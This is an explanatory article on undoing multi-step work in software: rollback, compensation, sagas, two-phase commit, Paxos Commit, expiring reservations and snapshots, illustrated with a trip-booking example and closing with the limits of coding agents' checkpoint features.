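# Sagas, compensating transactions and rollback: undoing the steps of software systems and AI agent plans

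## What undoing a step means in software

Software often carries out a task in several steps, and it can stop between any two of them. A bank's computer takes money out of one account and loses power before paying it into another. A shop's system charges a card and then finds no stock. Rollback, compensating transactions and sagas are methods for moving from a half-finished state to one the people involved can accept. Rollback restores an earlier saved state, as if the later steps had not happened in that system. A compensating transaction, or compensation, is a new action that counteracts a completed one, such as a refund for a charge. A saga is a sequence of separately completed steps, each with a compensation to run if a later step fails.

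Database engineers worked out much of this in the 1970s and 1980s. The problem arises again with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a file system or a booking service. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's whole task as a transaction. It commits only if the execution meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system has to roll back the intermediate effects or compensate for them. Rollback is rare in research on agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) counts 27 works with any rollback mechanism in a corpus of 435.

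### Transaction, commit and abort

A bank transfer is the standard example. LibreTexts' *Atomicity*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, breaks it into small instructions: read the first balance, subtract the amount, write the result back, then read the second balance, add the amount and write that back. If the power fails between the two writes, the money has left the first account but hasn't reached the second. Moving the writes closer together shortens the time in which this can happen but doesn't eliminate it.

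A transaction is a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Committing a transaction makes its effects permanent, and aborting it discards them. According to PostgreSQL's *Transactions*, a page in that database's manual, the states between a transaction's operations are not visible to other transactions running at the same time.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea of a transaction to contract law. Two parties negotiate, and either can withdraw until they sign a contract that binds them both. After that, unless the contract was illegal to begin with, they can repair a bad deal only by making another one. Similarly, a database transaction can be aborted only before it commits.

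### How a database takes a transaction back

The database keeps the old values it needs to undo a change in a log, a file to which it only adds records. Suppose account A holds 300 dollars, account B holds 100, and a customer moves 10 dollars from A to B. The database first appends a record with the transfer's identifier, the name of account A, the old value (300) and the new value (290), then overwrites A's balance. It does the same for B and finally appends a record of the commit.

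The order matters because overwriting destroys the old figure. If the system crashed after an unlogged change, the disk would hold a wrong balance, with no way to find or correct it. To abort a transaction, the procedure in LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity II* reads the log backwards, restores the old value from each of the transaction's records, and stops at the record that marks the transaction's beginning.

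A crash wipes the computer's working memory but usually leaves the disk intact. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, explains that in System R, an experimental IBM database, a transaction committed at the instant its commit record appeared on disk. If the machine crashed before then, the restart procedure removed the transaction's changes. If it crashed afterwards, the procedure used the new values in the log to complete them.

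The restart procedure can crash too, so it has to be safe to run again from the beginning. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to 300 is idempotent, but adding 10 to it is not, because each repetition adds another 10. A recovery procedure that repeated the addition without checking whether it had already been applied would leave the balance too high.

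Database systems undo transactions routinely. In the experience of Gray and colleagues, about 97 percent of transactions succeeded, and nearly all the rest failed because a user typed something wrong or cancelled. At one transaction per second, that meant an undo about twice a minute, whereas the system restarted after a crash only every few days. Course notes from MIT (2002) don't really count an abort as a failure, since work is lost only on request. They reserve the word "catastrophe" for the loss of both the stored data and the permanent log, because that leaves nothing to recover from.

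### Why an abort stops at the edge of the database

An abort is possible when the database still has the old values and nobody else has acted on the new ones. Databases commonly use locks to keep other transactions away from changed data until the commit. Without that protection, a second transaction could read the new balance, act on it and commit, and aborting the first transaction could no longer put everything right.

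Outside the database both conditions fail. An external effect is a change in a system, person or place that the acting program cannot restore by itself, such as a seat booked with an airline, an email delivered to someone's inbox or banknotes handed to a customer. According to *Always-On Agents*, such effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the thing it changed. Gray had already separated "protected" actions, which the database must be able to undo, from "real" ones such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps. His illustration was Theseus, who could undo his entry into the Labyrinth by following his thread back out, but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

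System R's designers did not at first connect messages to the recovery system, so application programs wrote to the user's terminal through the operating system's ordinary channels. The sample program for a funds transfer displays its success message just before it commits. If the system crashed between the two steps, the customer would see a confirmation of a transfer that the database then undid. Gray and colleagues called the omission "a major design error".

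Once a transaction has committed, an abort cannot undo even its changes inside the database. If a company has underpaid someone, Gray's remedy is another transaction that pays the difference. He still held that view 25 years later, in The Register's interview *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006). He said accountants had been right from the start that the best one can do is run a new transaction that reverses the old one as far as possible.

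### When the caller does not know what happened

Unlike in the cases so far, a program working over a network may be unable to determine which steps took effect. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Leach's article for the payments company Stripe, lists three ways a call to another computer can go wrong. The connection may never open, the call may break off while the other computer is working on it, or the other computer may finish the work but lose the connection before its reply gets through.

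Programmers set a timeout to limit how long a program waits for a reply. Reaching the timeout only ends the wait. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that the side effects may still have happened. This leaves the caller with an uncertain outcome, because it cannot tell whether the action took effect. If it tries again, it may charge a customer twice, and if it moves on, it may leave a charge that nobody cancels.

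The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with the request and repeats on every retry. In Leach's account, a server that has already processed the key returns the stored result without charging the card again. If the first request never arrived, the server treats the retry as new. Retrying removes the uncertainty by making sure the action happens, which is awkward for a program that is now abandoning the whole task. It must then complete the booking in order to cancel it, unless the other company offers a way to look the booking up.

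Some services don't accept such a key. For those, AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, part of the documentation for a tool that runs multi-step programs, recommends recording the start of the step before running it and never running it again after an interruption. This runs the step at most once, rather than exactly once as the documentation says, because a crash after the record and before the charge leaves no charge. The program avoids a duplicate charge, but after an interruption it still has to find out whether the first charge went through.

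### Three ways to protect a task

Faced with a task of several steps, a designer can hold effects back, restore a saved state, or compensate.

Holding back means letting nothing take effect until everything is ready. A text editor does this when it makes all its changes in a working copy of a file and swaps the copy for the original at the end. LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity I* gives the general rule that before the commit point, a program must be able to back out without leaving a trace, so it may not print a cheque or fire a missile. After the commit point it must run to the end, so it has to secure every resource it will need before that point. This is hard when the resources belong to other companies, which may be unable to reserve something without selling it.

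Rollback lets changes happen and then restores the earlier state. A database abort does this by restoring the old values from the log. It also relies on holding back, because locks hide the changes from other transactions in the meantime. An abort therefore works only inside the database, since the log contains no old value for an airline's seat map and the database can't lock a colleague's inbox.

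Compensation means taking a new action to counteract a step that has already happened. Bookkeepers have worked this way since the shopkeepers of 14th-century Padua, who never erased a wrong entry but wrote another to reverse it. Compensation can work where rollback cannot, but only if the other party offers a counteracting action. The result may differ from the starting point, as when a fee is deducted from a refund.

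Real systems mix the three. *Cordon* (2026), a design for AI agents, rolls back local changes such as file edits, but must delay, audit or compensate for messages and network requests. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also delays whatever effects it can, and after an abort it compensates for the reversible ones that have already taken effect.

### A known way back after every step

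A stricter arrangement is a step-level fallback, which requires a known undo path after each step of the task. An undo path is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to an acceptable state. An acceptable state is one that somebody has declared in advance to be a tolerable place to stop, such as the original state or the original state minus a fee.

A recovery path has to handle the whole situation after a step, so listing an opposite for each step is not enough. The path after step three has to deal with whatever steps one and two left behind. It also has to work from unplanned states, including one where step three timed out and may or may not have happened.

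Gray sketched a mechanism for this in 1981. Each completed sub-transaction would return the name of its compensating transaction and the details needed to run it, and the parent task would keep these in a log that the user could read. If no program could compensate for a step, the last resort was a message asking a human for help. Gray's example was a travel agent who deals separately with airlines, hotels and car rental companies. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each company treats its own booking as a complete transaction, which the agent can cancel under that company's terms but cannot abort.

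### The trip

A version of that trip is the running example from here on. A program is supposed to book a flight for 400 dollars with free cancellation, then a hotel for 300 dollars with a 50-dollar cancellation fee, then a car for 120 dollars with free cancellation, and finally email three colleagues about the trip. Each company charges the card when it confirms the booking. The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but the car booking fails.

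At that moment 700 dollars have left the card, two companies hold reservations, and the emails are still unsent.

| What exists | Holding back | Rollback | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight reservation, 400 dollars charged | Too late | Out of the program's reach | Cancel; 400 dollars come back |
| Hotel reservation, 300 dollars charged | Too late | Out of the program's reach | Cancel; 250 dollars come back |
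| Car, if the company refused | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Car, if the request timed out: perhaps a reservation and a 120-dollar charge | Too late | Out of the program's reach | Find out, then cancel without a fee |
| Three unsent emails | Works; the program does not send them | Not needed | Not needed |
| The program's own record of the trip | Too late | Possible, but dangerous | Add an entry for each cancellation |

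In the last row, the program could easily restore its own database to the state before the trip, but this would delete the confirmation numbers for two reservations that still exist. It would also remove any sign that 700 dollars are missing, so the database would look clean.

If the traveller counts "no bookings and at most 50 dollars lost" as acceptable, the program has an undo path after every booking. Cancelling after the flight booking costs nothing, and cancelling after the hotel booking or a successful car booking costs 50 dollars. A different traveller might prefer to keep the flight and the hotel and take a taxi if the car booking fails, so nothing would need to be cancelled. The bookings alone don't show which outcome the traveller would accept, so someone has to specify that before the program starts. The emails are harder to undo, because cancelling the trip still leaves three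 people who have read that it is happening, and the program can only email them again.

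## Two-phase commit

In the trip, the airline and the hotel had sold their bookings before anyone knew whether there was a car. In two-phase commit, every participant promises that it can commit before any of them does. One program, the coordinator, collects the promises and decides whether they all commit. Databases use the protocol to run a single transaction across several machines. Travel companies generally don't use it, but this example assumes that the airline, the hotel and the car company all do, with the trip program as coordinator.

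### Votes, records and messages

The protocol depends on what each machine has written to its log before it sends each message. Most early descriptions were vague about this, but *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) specifies it for R\*, IBM's successor to System R for data spread over several sites. The paper distinguishes ordinary log writes from forced ones, where the program waits until the record is on disk before continuing. For the trip, the protocol runs as follows.

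1. The coordinator sends a prepare request to all three companies at once.
2. Each company checks whether it can deliver. The airline sets a seat aside, forces a prepare record to its log and votes yes. A company that can't deliver forces an abort record, votes no, releases whatever it held and forgets the matter.
3. If all three votes are yes, the coordinator forces a commit record. This is the commit point, and from here on it can tell the traveller that the booking stands. After a single no, or a vote that never arrives, it forces an abort record instead.
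4. The coordinator sends out the decision. Each company that voted yes forces a matching record to its own log and sends an acknowledgement. It then either completes the sale and charges the card, or releases what it had set aside.
5. After the last acknowledgement, the coordinator writes an end record, which it need not force, and forgets the trip.

If the car company has nothing left, it votes no, and the airline and the hotel release the seat and the room, which they had held but not sold. The traveller loses nothing, compared with 50 dollars under compensation. A timeout is also less of a problem, because if the car company's vote gets lost, the coordinator aborts without finding out whether a car is on hold. If the car company did vote yes, it will ask for the outcome and learn that the trip was cancelled.

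Each record has to reach the disk before the message that depends on it. Otherwise a crash between the two can split the outcome.

| Message | On the sender's disk first | What a crash could do if the message went first |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare request | Nothing | No harm: the coordinator restarts and aborts, and nobody has sold anything |
| Yes vote | Prepare record | The company restarts, finds no trace of its promise and aborts, while the others may commit |
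| Commit | Coordinator's commit record | The coordinator restarts and aborts, although one company may already have sold |
| Acknowledgement | Company's own commit record | The company restarts still undecided and asks a coordinator that may have forgotten the trip |

In the last case the company would get the wrong answer, because a coordinator with no record of a transaction replies "abort". That reply is normally safe, since the coordinator deletes its record of a committed transaction only after every participant has acknowledged the commit. Mohan and colleagues used the same rule in presumed abort, a variant of two-phase commit that reduces overhead by requiring no forced log records or acknowledgements for aborts.

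### After a yes vote

A participant can abort at any time before it votes, but after voting yes it cannot commit or abort on its own. If the coordinator crashes at that point, the participant must wait until it can learn the outcome.

If the hotel stops waiting and releases the room, the airline may already have received a commit message and sold the seat. If the hotel goes ahead and charges the card, the car company may have voted no. The hotel could ask the other two, and if either knows the decision, the problem is solved. But they may be waiting as well. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes this case, in which the coordinator fails after every vote has come in and the participants cannot tell what it decided. The coordinator may have forced its commit record to disk and told the traveller that the trip was booked just before it failed.

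When the coordinator restarts, it reads its log. If it finds a commit record, it resends the commit message until every participant has acknowledged it. If it finds no decision, it aborts. Until the hotel receives the outcome, it has to keep the room locked so that another guest can't take the room it has promised.

In a database, the lock also blocks users not involved in the stuck transaction. According to Oracle's *Managing Distributed Transactions*, they get an error message naming the in-doubt transaction. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* warns that a transaction left in this state also keeps the database from reclaiming storage and, in extreme cases, could make it shut down.

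If an outage lasts a long time, a human can decide the outcome. R\* let operators list the waiting participants and force each one to commit or abort. Mohan and colleagues suggested that if only the network link was down, the operator could telephone the coordinator's site and ask for the coordinator's decision. Oracle has commands for the same purpose and tells administrators to use them only if the locks are blocking other users or the repair will take too long. The administrator should first look for a database that has already committed or rolled back the transaction, and do the same.

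Without such a database, the administrator has to guess. A wrong guess leaves the transaction committed in one place and rolled back in another, and someone then has to correct the data by hand. Programmers can choose the less harmful error in advance by attaching advice for the administrators to the transaction. In Oracle's example, a transaction moves an employee's record from one database to another, and the programmer attaches advice to commit the insertion but roll back the deletion. If both administrators follow the advice, the company may end up with two copies of the record, but it can't lose the record.

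### The price of agreement

Committing the trip takes twelve messages, with a request, vote, decision and acknowledgement for each company. For n participants, the total is 4n. Gray and Lamport count 3n − 1 because they leave out the acknowledgements and let one participant start the protocol by sending its vote without being asked. For five participants, that is 14 messages instead of 20. The commit also needs seven forced log writes, two at each company and one at the coordinator, and each write makes the company or coordinator wait for its disk.

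The participants also have to be reachable at the same time. If each of five participants is reachable 99.9 percent of the time and their outages are independent, all five are reachable together about 99.5 percent of the time (0.999⁵). Each participant is unreachable for about 9 hours a year, but at least one of the five is unreachable for about 44 hours. With fifty participants, all are reachable together about 95 percent of the time.

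A participant outage does less damage than a coordinator crash. If a participant is unavailable before it votes, the transaction aborts and the traveller can try again later. If it fails after voting yes, the other participants can finish without it, and it receives the decision when it recovers.

Mohan and colleagues thought blocking was rare enough to tolerate. The protocol takes up a small part of a transaction's life, so a coordinator seldom crashes while it is running, whereas a more elaborate protocol would slow down every transaction. This trade-off is sensible if outages are short and infrequent, as they expected in a well-managed system, but it seems less sensible when the coordinator belongs to someone else.

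### Replicating the coordinator

Appointing a second coordinator when the first stops responding can leave two active at once, because the first may only be slow. Participants would then receive instructions from both. Gray and Lamport point out that a standard textbook's description of this fix omits what a participant should do in that case.

Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, uses a consensus algorithm, which lets a group of machines agree on one value and keep to it even if some of them fail. The algorithm, Paxos, is widely used and needs 2F + 1 machines to survive F failures, so three machines can survive the loss of one. Each participant in the transaction sends its vote to the group, which reaches a separate agreement on each vote. The transaction commits only if the group has agreed on "prepared" for every participant.

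One machine acts as leader and announces the result. If it crashes, another can take over, read the recorded votes from any majority of the group and finish the transaction. If a participant's vote is missing and the group has not settled on a value for it, the new leader proposes "aborted" for that participant. Having two leaders at once can delay the result but cannot produce conflicting outcomes, because the group can settle on only one value for each vote.

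When machines share roles to save traffic, a transaction with five participants takes 12 messages under two-phase commit. Paxos Commit takes 17 with protection against one failure, and a faster version takes 20. With no failures tolerated (F = 0), the group shrinks to a single machine and the protocol is essentially two-phase commit. Even with replication, the transaction stalls if a majority of the group is down or messages take too long.

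Google's Spanner database kept two-phase commit but replicated each participant, including the coordinator. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes each participant as a group of replicas that uses Paxos to keep a shared log. The prepare and commit records therefore survive the loss of any single machine, and another replica can take over as leader. Corbett and colleagues note that Gray and Lamport's protocol needs more messages than two-phase commit, which would add to the overhead of commits between distant sites.

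In one test, Corbett and colleagues killed all the servers in the zone that held every group's leader, without warning. Reads almost stopped, but about ten seconds later every group had a new leader. The test measured reads rather than commits, but a stuck transaction also needs a new leader before it can proceed. A participant that once had to wait for someone to repair a machine might therefore wait only seconds.

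The delays in normal operation were modest too. A commit took 17 milliseconds on average with one participant, 43 with fifty and 151 with two hundred. In Google's advertising system, which had replicas on both coasts of the United States, commits across several sites averaged 103 milliseconds, compared with 72 at a single site.

### Helland's case against distributed transactions

Pat Helland had worked on transactions since 1982, including on a system that ran two-phase commit between distant machines. In 2007 he nevertheless advised developers of very large applications to avoid transactions that span machines. The 2017 update of his *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* compares a system that relies on such transactions to an aeroplane that needs all its engines to fly, so each extra engine makes it less reliable.

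Helland proposes dividing the data into "entities", each small enough to fit on one machine, and never letting a transaction touch two of them. Entities send each other messages, which may arrive twice, so each entity has to record which ones it has already handled. If an order needs goods from a warehouse, the order requests a tentative reservation and later confirms or cancels it. Until then, the warehouse records the uncertainty as reserved stock, where a database would have held a lock, and the application's programmers have to manage it.

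Corbett and colleagues cite Helland's 2007 paper as one of several arguing that two-phase commit harms performance or availability too much. They would rather have programmers use transactions and fix performance problems as they arise than always code around the lack of transactions. In his update, Helland credits their system, Spanner, with excellent availability at very large scale, but objects that most developers have no access to such a system.

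Since Spanner, the argument about engines largely no longer holds, at least for data under one owner. But Helland also argued that applications may have to cross "trust boundaries" and work with different platforms. Spanner's two hundred participants all belonged to Google. An airline and a hotel chain are unlikely to move their bookings into a common database so that a third party's program can commit to both at once.

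### Why every party has to be able to prepare

Some databases do let an outside program coordinate them. PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions* describes a command that prepares a transaction, after which the only options are to commit it or roll it back. The command follows XA, an industry standard that lets one coordinator work with databases from different makers. Even so, *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a PostgreSQL manual page copied by the database company Crunchy Data, recommends switching the feature off unless a coordinator is in place, because people forget to finish prepared transactions, which then cause problems.

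A participant that has prepared can no longer refuse to commit, but it can still undo its work. If the hotel and the car company can't prepare and offer only "book now", the program has to complete one booking while the other company can still refuse. Neither changing the order of the calls nor using a better coordinator solves this problem.

Two-phase commit can still work if only one party lacks a prepare operation. The program collects yes votes from all the others and calls that party last, then commits the others if the call succeeds and rolls them back if it fails. Oracle does something similar among its own databases, where one commits first and the rest follow. But if the reply to the last call gets lost, the others have to keep their locks until the program finds out what happened.

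Mail servers have no prepare operation, meaning no standard command to promise delivery and then wait. A server can refuse a message until it has accepted the text, and after that it goes ahead with delivery. Most web interfaces work the same way. A request to charge a card or publish a post takes effect at once, and the reply reports the result.

An outside program can't supply the missing step. It can check whether a car is available, but the company may still rent the car to somebody else a second later. It can also put a wrapper in front of the mail server that votes yes and sends the emails only after the commit. Some agent runtimes delay steps in this way. However, the server can still reject the emails after the wrapper has voted yes, and the three colleagues might then never hear about a trip that is already paid for. The traveller can probably accept that, but it means the trip and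 the emails are not one atomic action.

A hotel company has good reason not to offer a prepare operation to strangers, because anyone could then lock up rooms free of charge for as long as the coordinator, a machine the company doesn't control, stays down. Without one, a program booking a room must book first and cancel later if necessary, as a saga does, unless the company is willing to offer a hold that expires.

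### Reservations that expire

Try-Confirm/Cancel is a protocol built on such promises. Pardon and Pautasso's *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (2014) shows how it could work over ordinary web requests, using the example of a journey with two airlines. The program asks each airline for a reservation and receives a web address for it, along with an expiry time. Once it has both reservations, it confirms them. If one airline has no seat, the program cancels the other reservation or lets it expire. If a reply gets lost, the program can safely repeat the confirmation or cancellation. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes the same pattern in a commercial product.

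Pardon and Pautasso explain that retrying is not enough by itself because some failures are permanent. A program can resend a lost message, but it can't book a seat on a full flight however often it tries. They also say that the pattern provides only atomicity. It does not isolate transactions from one another as database locks do, so it suits reservations and purchases where isolation doesn't matter.

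The expiry time protects the hotel from waiting indefinitely for a crashed coordinator. It is a forced abort that both sides have agreed on in advance, and it carries the same risk as an operator's guess. Suppose all three reservations expire at 10:15. The program confirms the flight two seconds before the deadline, and its message to the hotel arrives one second after it. The airline has charged 400 dollars, but the hotel has released the room. A coordinator can reduce the risk by refusing to start confirming when the deadline is close, but a slow network can still delay a message past it. Pardon and Pautasso have the coordinator report which reservations it managed to confirm and leave the rest to a human.

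## Restoring state from snapshots and checkpoints

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a system's state to which the system can later return. A program can restore its own snapshot without anyone's agreement, whereas two-phase commit requires a promise from every company. If the trip program crashes, it can load its latest snapshot and continue from there instead of starting again. Loading the snapshot doesn't return the airline's and hotel's systems to their earlier states, and most problems with snapshots come from the resulting mismatch.

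### Savepoints inside a transaction

An abort throws away a whole transaction, which is wasteful if only the last part went wrong. System R therefore let programs set savepoints, which are points in a transaction that they could return to without losing the earlier work. Gray and colleagues give the example of a ticket agent who books a journey of several flights. The program sets a savepoint before and after each flight and stores its variables and the contents of the agent's screen there. If the third flight is full, the program returns to the savepoint after the second, and the agent doesn't have to retype the first two.

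Returning to a savepoint works like an abort that stops partway. *Transactional Information Systems* (Weikum and Vossen, 2002) shows how a database avoids undoing the same change twice when a transaction returns to savepoints more than once. Suppose a transaction changes items a and b, sets a savepoint, changes c, sets a second savepoint, and changes d and e. Returning to the second savepoint restores e and then d. For each item it restores, the database adds a log record with a pointer to the next older change it still has to undo. If the transaction then changes f and returns to the first savepoint, the database restores f, follows the pointers past d and e, and restores c. Without the pointers, it would undo d and e again. By then another transaction might have changed them and committed, and the second undo would erase that transaction's changes.

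Savepoints last only as long as the transaction, so a system restart can remove them all. They also work only while the transaction's changes are uncommitted. Gray and colleagues contrast System R with systems that committed the database changes after every message from the user. In those systems, the ticket agent had to delete the earlier steps by hand when something went wrong, or the programmer had to write a separate undo log. The trip program has the same problem because each company commits its own booking immediately.

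### Snapshots of a disk or a whole machine

Undoing changes from a log works only if the software recorded them correctly. A disk snapshot doesn't depend on that, because it preserves the stored data whatever the programs did to it. Copying a whole disk every few minutes would take too long, so storage systems use copy-on-write. At first the snapshot shares all its blocks with the live disk. When a program changes a block, the system keeps the old version for the snapshot and gives the live disk a new one. If programs change 5 gigabytes of a 500-gigabyte disk, the snapshot takes up about 5 gigabytes.

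Restoring a snapshot can be just as quick. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, restored snapshots on a commercial storage server in about 8 seconds, regardless of how many users' mail it held. But restoring an old snapshot on that server destroyed all the later ones, so an operator who went back too far could not return to a later state. Brown and Patterson avoided this by first taking a snapshot of the present state and then copying the old files over the live ones. This took 590 seconds with 10,000 users' mail.

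A disk snapshot taken while programs are running can interrupt their work partway through, and it misses any data they still hold in memory. A database can handle this by running the same recovery procedure on the restored disk that it would run after a power cut. Brown and Patterson relied on the mail server to do something similar, and paused it while they took the snapshot. A snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, can also include the memory. Its programs then resume mid-calculation, but the computers they were exchanging data with have kept running since the snapshot.

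### A message received but never sent

Choosing snapshots is harder when several programs exchange messages. Suppose the traveller's employer runs one program that makes bookings and another that manages the travel budget. The booking program saves a checkpoint at 10:00. At 10:05 it sends the budget program a request to set aside 400 dollars for a flight. The budget program does so and saves its own checkpoint at 10:10. Then the booking program crashes and restarts from its 10:00 checkpoint. The budget program is still holding money for a request that the booking program has no record of making. If the booking program sends the request again, the budget program sets aside another 400 dollars, for a total of 800.

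*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls this combination of states inconsistent, because it could never occur in a run without failures. The opposite combination, in which the booking program's checkpoint comes after the request and the budget program's comes before it, is consistent, because the message looks as though it is still travelling between them. If the programs are written to assume a reliable network, the recovery system has to save the message with the checkpoints and deliver it after the restart.

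To repair the inconsistent case, the budget program has to go back to a state before 10:05, although it never failed. If each program picks its own times for checkpoints, the rollback can spread further:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both programs save a checkpoint |
| 10:05 | The booking program sends message 1 to the budget program |
| 10:10 | The budget program saves a checkpoint |
| 10:15 | The budget program sends message 2 to the booking program |
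| 10:20 | The booking program saves a checkpoint |
| 10:25 | The booking program sends message 3 to the budget program |
| 10:30 | The budget program saves a checkpoint |
| 10:35 | The booking program crashes |

The booking program returns to 10:20, before it sent message 3. The budget program has received that message, so it goes back to 10:10. At 10:10 it had not yet sent message 2, but the booking program had received that message by 10:20, so the booking program returns to 10:00. At 10:00 it had not yet sent message 1, which the budget program had received by 10:10, so the budget program returns to 10:00 too. Because of this chain of rollbacks, called the domino effect, both programs lose 35 minutes of work and the three later checkpoints are useless.

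Programs can prevent it by coordinating their checkpoints. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a method by Chandy and Lamport in which one program saves a checkpoint and sends every other program a marker before it sends anything else. Each of the other programs saves a checkpoint when it receives its first marker, then passes the marker on before sending any further messages. In the table, the booking program would send a marker at 10:20. The budget program would receive it before message 3 and save its state then, so the checkpoints could not show message 3 as received but not sent. This works if the network loses no messages and delivers them in order. A cruder method, which applies two-phase commit to saving state, stops all the programs, collects a tentative checkpoint from each, and makes the checkpoints permanent once every program has reported.

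Alternatively, each program can log the messages it receives. After a crash, it loads its own checkpoint and processes the logged messages again in their original order. If the log is complete, the program returns to its state just before the crash, and no other program has to roll back. The method assumes that a program with the same starting state and the same inputs always does the same thing. Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, calls this "repeatable execution". The log must also include anything else that could change the program's behaviour, such as when a device interrupts it.

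### The output commit problem

One recovery system controls both the booking and budget programs, so it can roll them back together. It doesn't control printers, cash machines or people, so Elnozahy and colleagues treat the outside world as one special participant that never rolls back.

Suppose the trip program emails the three colleagues and crashes before it saves another checkpoint. After the restart, its records show the emails as unsent. It may send them again, or choose a different hotel and contradict the first emails. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the "output commit problem", which they trace to Strom and Yemini's 1985 work. Before a program sends anything to the outside world, the system must make sure it can recover the state from which the program sends it.

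This takes time. With coordinated checkpoints, all the programs need a new checkpoint before any of them can send output. Logging is usually faster, since the output only has to wait until the messages that led to it are on disk. In Strom and Yemini's design, programs process messages and send new ones to each other without waiting for the log to reach disk. Every message carries a list of what it depends on, and it may leave the system only after everything on that list is on disk. The system also saves input before acting on it, because a customer can't be relied on to type an order twice.

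The rule keeps a restarted system consistent with the output it has already sent, but it doesn't undo any of that output. Brown and Patterson note that log-based recovery systems forbid a rollback past the point where information has left the system. This restriction makes sense after a crash, when the lost work was sound and the system only needs to recreate it. It doesn't help an administrator who notices at noon that the system has been doing the wrong thing since nine and wants to roll back past three hours of output.

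### Rewinding an email store

Brown and Patterson built an email store that lets an administrator undo mistakes. Suppose she installed a faulty spam filter at nine. At noon she restores the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before nine. She repairs the filter, or makes any other change she likes. The system then replays everything users and senders did since the snapshot, using the repaired filter.

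The replay repeats requests rather than disk changes, because reapplying the old changes would also bring back the faulty filter's mistakes. A proxy, a program between the users and the mail server, records each request as one of 13 types, such as delivering a message or listing a folder. It also gives each message a permanent identifier, because the ordinary mail protocol numbers messages by their position in a folder, and "delete message 7" could delete a different message after the repair.

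By noon, however, users have read some of the mail. The system records a fingerprint of whatever it shows them and compares it with the result of the replay. If nobody had seen a message, the system leaves any change to it in place, since the change is probably the repair working as intended. If a message that someone had read has disappeared or changed, the system puts an apology and an explanation in the mailbox. This is the weakest form of compensation, because the user can't unread the original. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept it because they already accepted virus filters that replaced a message with a notice.

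Users may also have acted on what they read. If someone deleted a message after reading a version that the replay then changed, the deletion may no longer make sense. The system cancels the deletion, notifies the user, and lets them decide whether to delete the message again. It can do this only for actions inside the mail store. If the user had paid an invoice because of the message, the system would have no record of the payment.

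If the faulty settings rejected a message and the sender received a final failure notice, the system doesn't deliver the message during the replay, because the sender may have found another way to get in touch. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final notice, typically for four hours, and had the system immediately send a provisional one to tell the sender that it would keep trying. If an administrator finds the mistake before the final notice goes out, the message can still be delivered.

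In tests that simulated peak traffic from 10,000 users, the system replayed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they had originally arrived, so half an hour of traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. The log would fill a 120-gigabyte disk in about three weeks. The tests measured only speed and storage, and Brown and Patterson left it to a later study to test whether administrators recover better with such a tool. They also chose a fairly easy case, because a mail store mostly receives messages, and they explicitly left out recalling mail that had already gone out over the internet.

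### The good work that goes too

Without a replay, a restore discards every change made after the snapshot, including the correct ones. If the administrator had restored an ordinary backup, she would have undone the faulty filter's mistakes but also lost three hours of everyone's mail.

Restoring a disk snapshot undoes every change made since the snapshot was taken. Rolling back to a savepoint undoes only changes made by that transaction, because the database's log and locks keep each transaction's changes separate. If a shop restores its database from a nine o'clock snapshot to remove one bad price update, it also loses every order placed since nine, although the customers have paid and received confirmations. The longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more orders are lost. Reverting a program to an earlier version avoids this loss if the data is left as it is, but the old program must then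 work with the new data.

Brown and Patterson's replay depends on a complete record of what users wanted, in a form that still makes sense after the repair. Keeping such a record was feasible for email because email has a small set of standard requests. The email-specific half of their software took about two months of one person's work. A company whose staff also edit files directly and run their own scripts would have no single place to record what they wanted.

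### What a coding agent's checkpoint contains

Many coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf, let the programmer restore an earlier checkpoint, but this undoes only part of the agent's work. According to *Review and revert agent changes*, a page in the manual for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, the editor copies the affected files before it processes each request. Restoring a checkpoint puts those files back and removes the later part of the conversation. It doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services.

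Checkpoints can miss even some changes to local files. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints in its coding agent, Claude Code, cover only edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Rewinding generally doesn't undo changes made through shell commands, or most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. Programmers can't easily tell from the finished files which tool made which edit, so checking the result against version control is safer than assuming that rewinding undid everything.

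The products also differ in how they treat the user's later edits. *Checkpoints and rewind*, a manual page for Amazon's coding tool Kiro, warns that if the user edits a file after the agent has changed it, restoring the earlier checkpoint erases the user's edits. GitHub's page about its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, contradicts itself. According to the main text, the agent skips any file that the user has since changed, but according to a warning box, it reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits. Until GitHub corrects the page, it is safer to save a separate copy before restoring.

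Rolling back code does not always roll back the database. Replit, a service for building and running applications, includes the development database in its checkpoints but leaves it unchanged in a rollback unless the user selects it. A rollback never automatically restores the production database, which holds real customers' data. Leaving a database unchanged protects legitimate records, but if the agent has renamed a column, the restored code may use the old name and fail.

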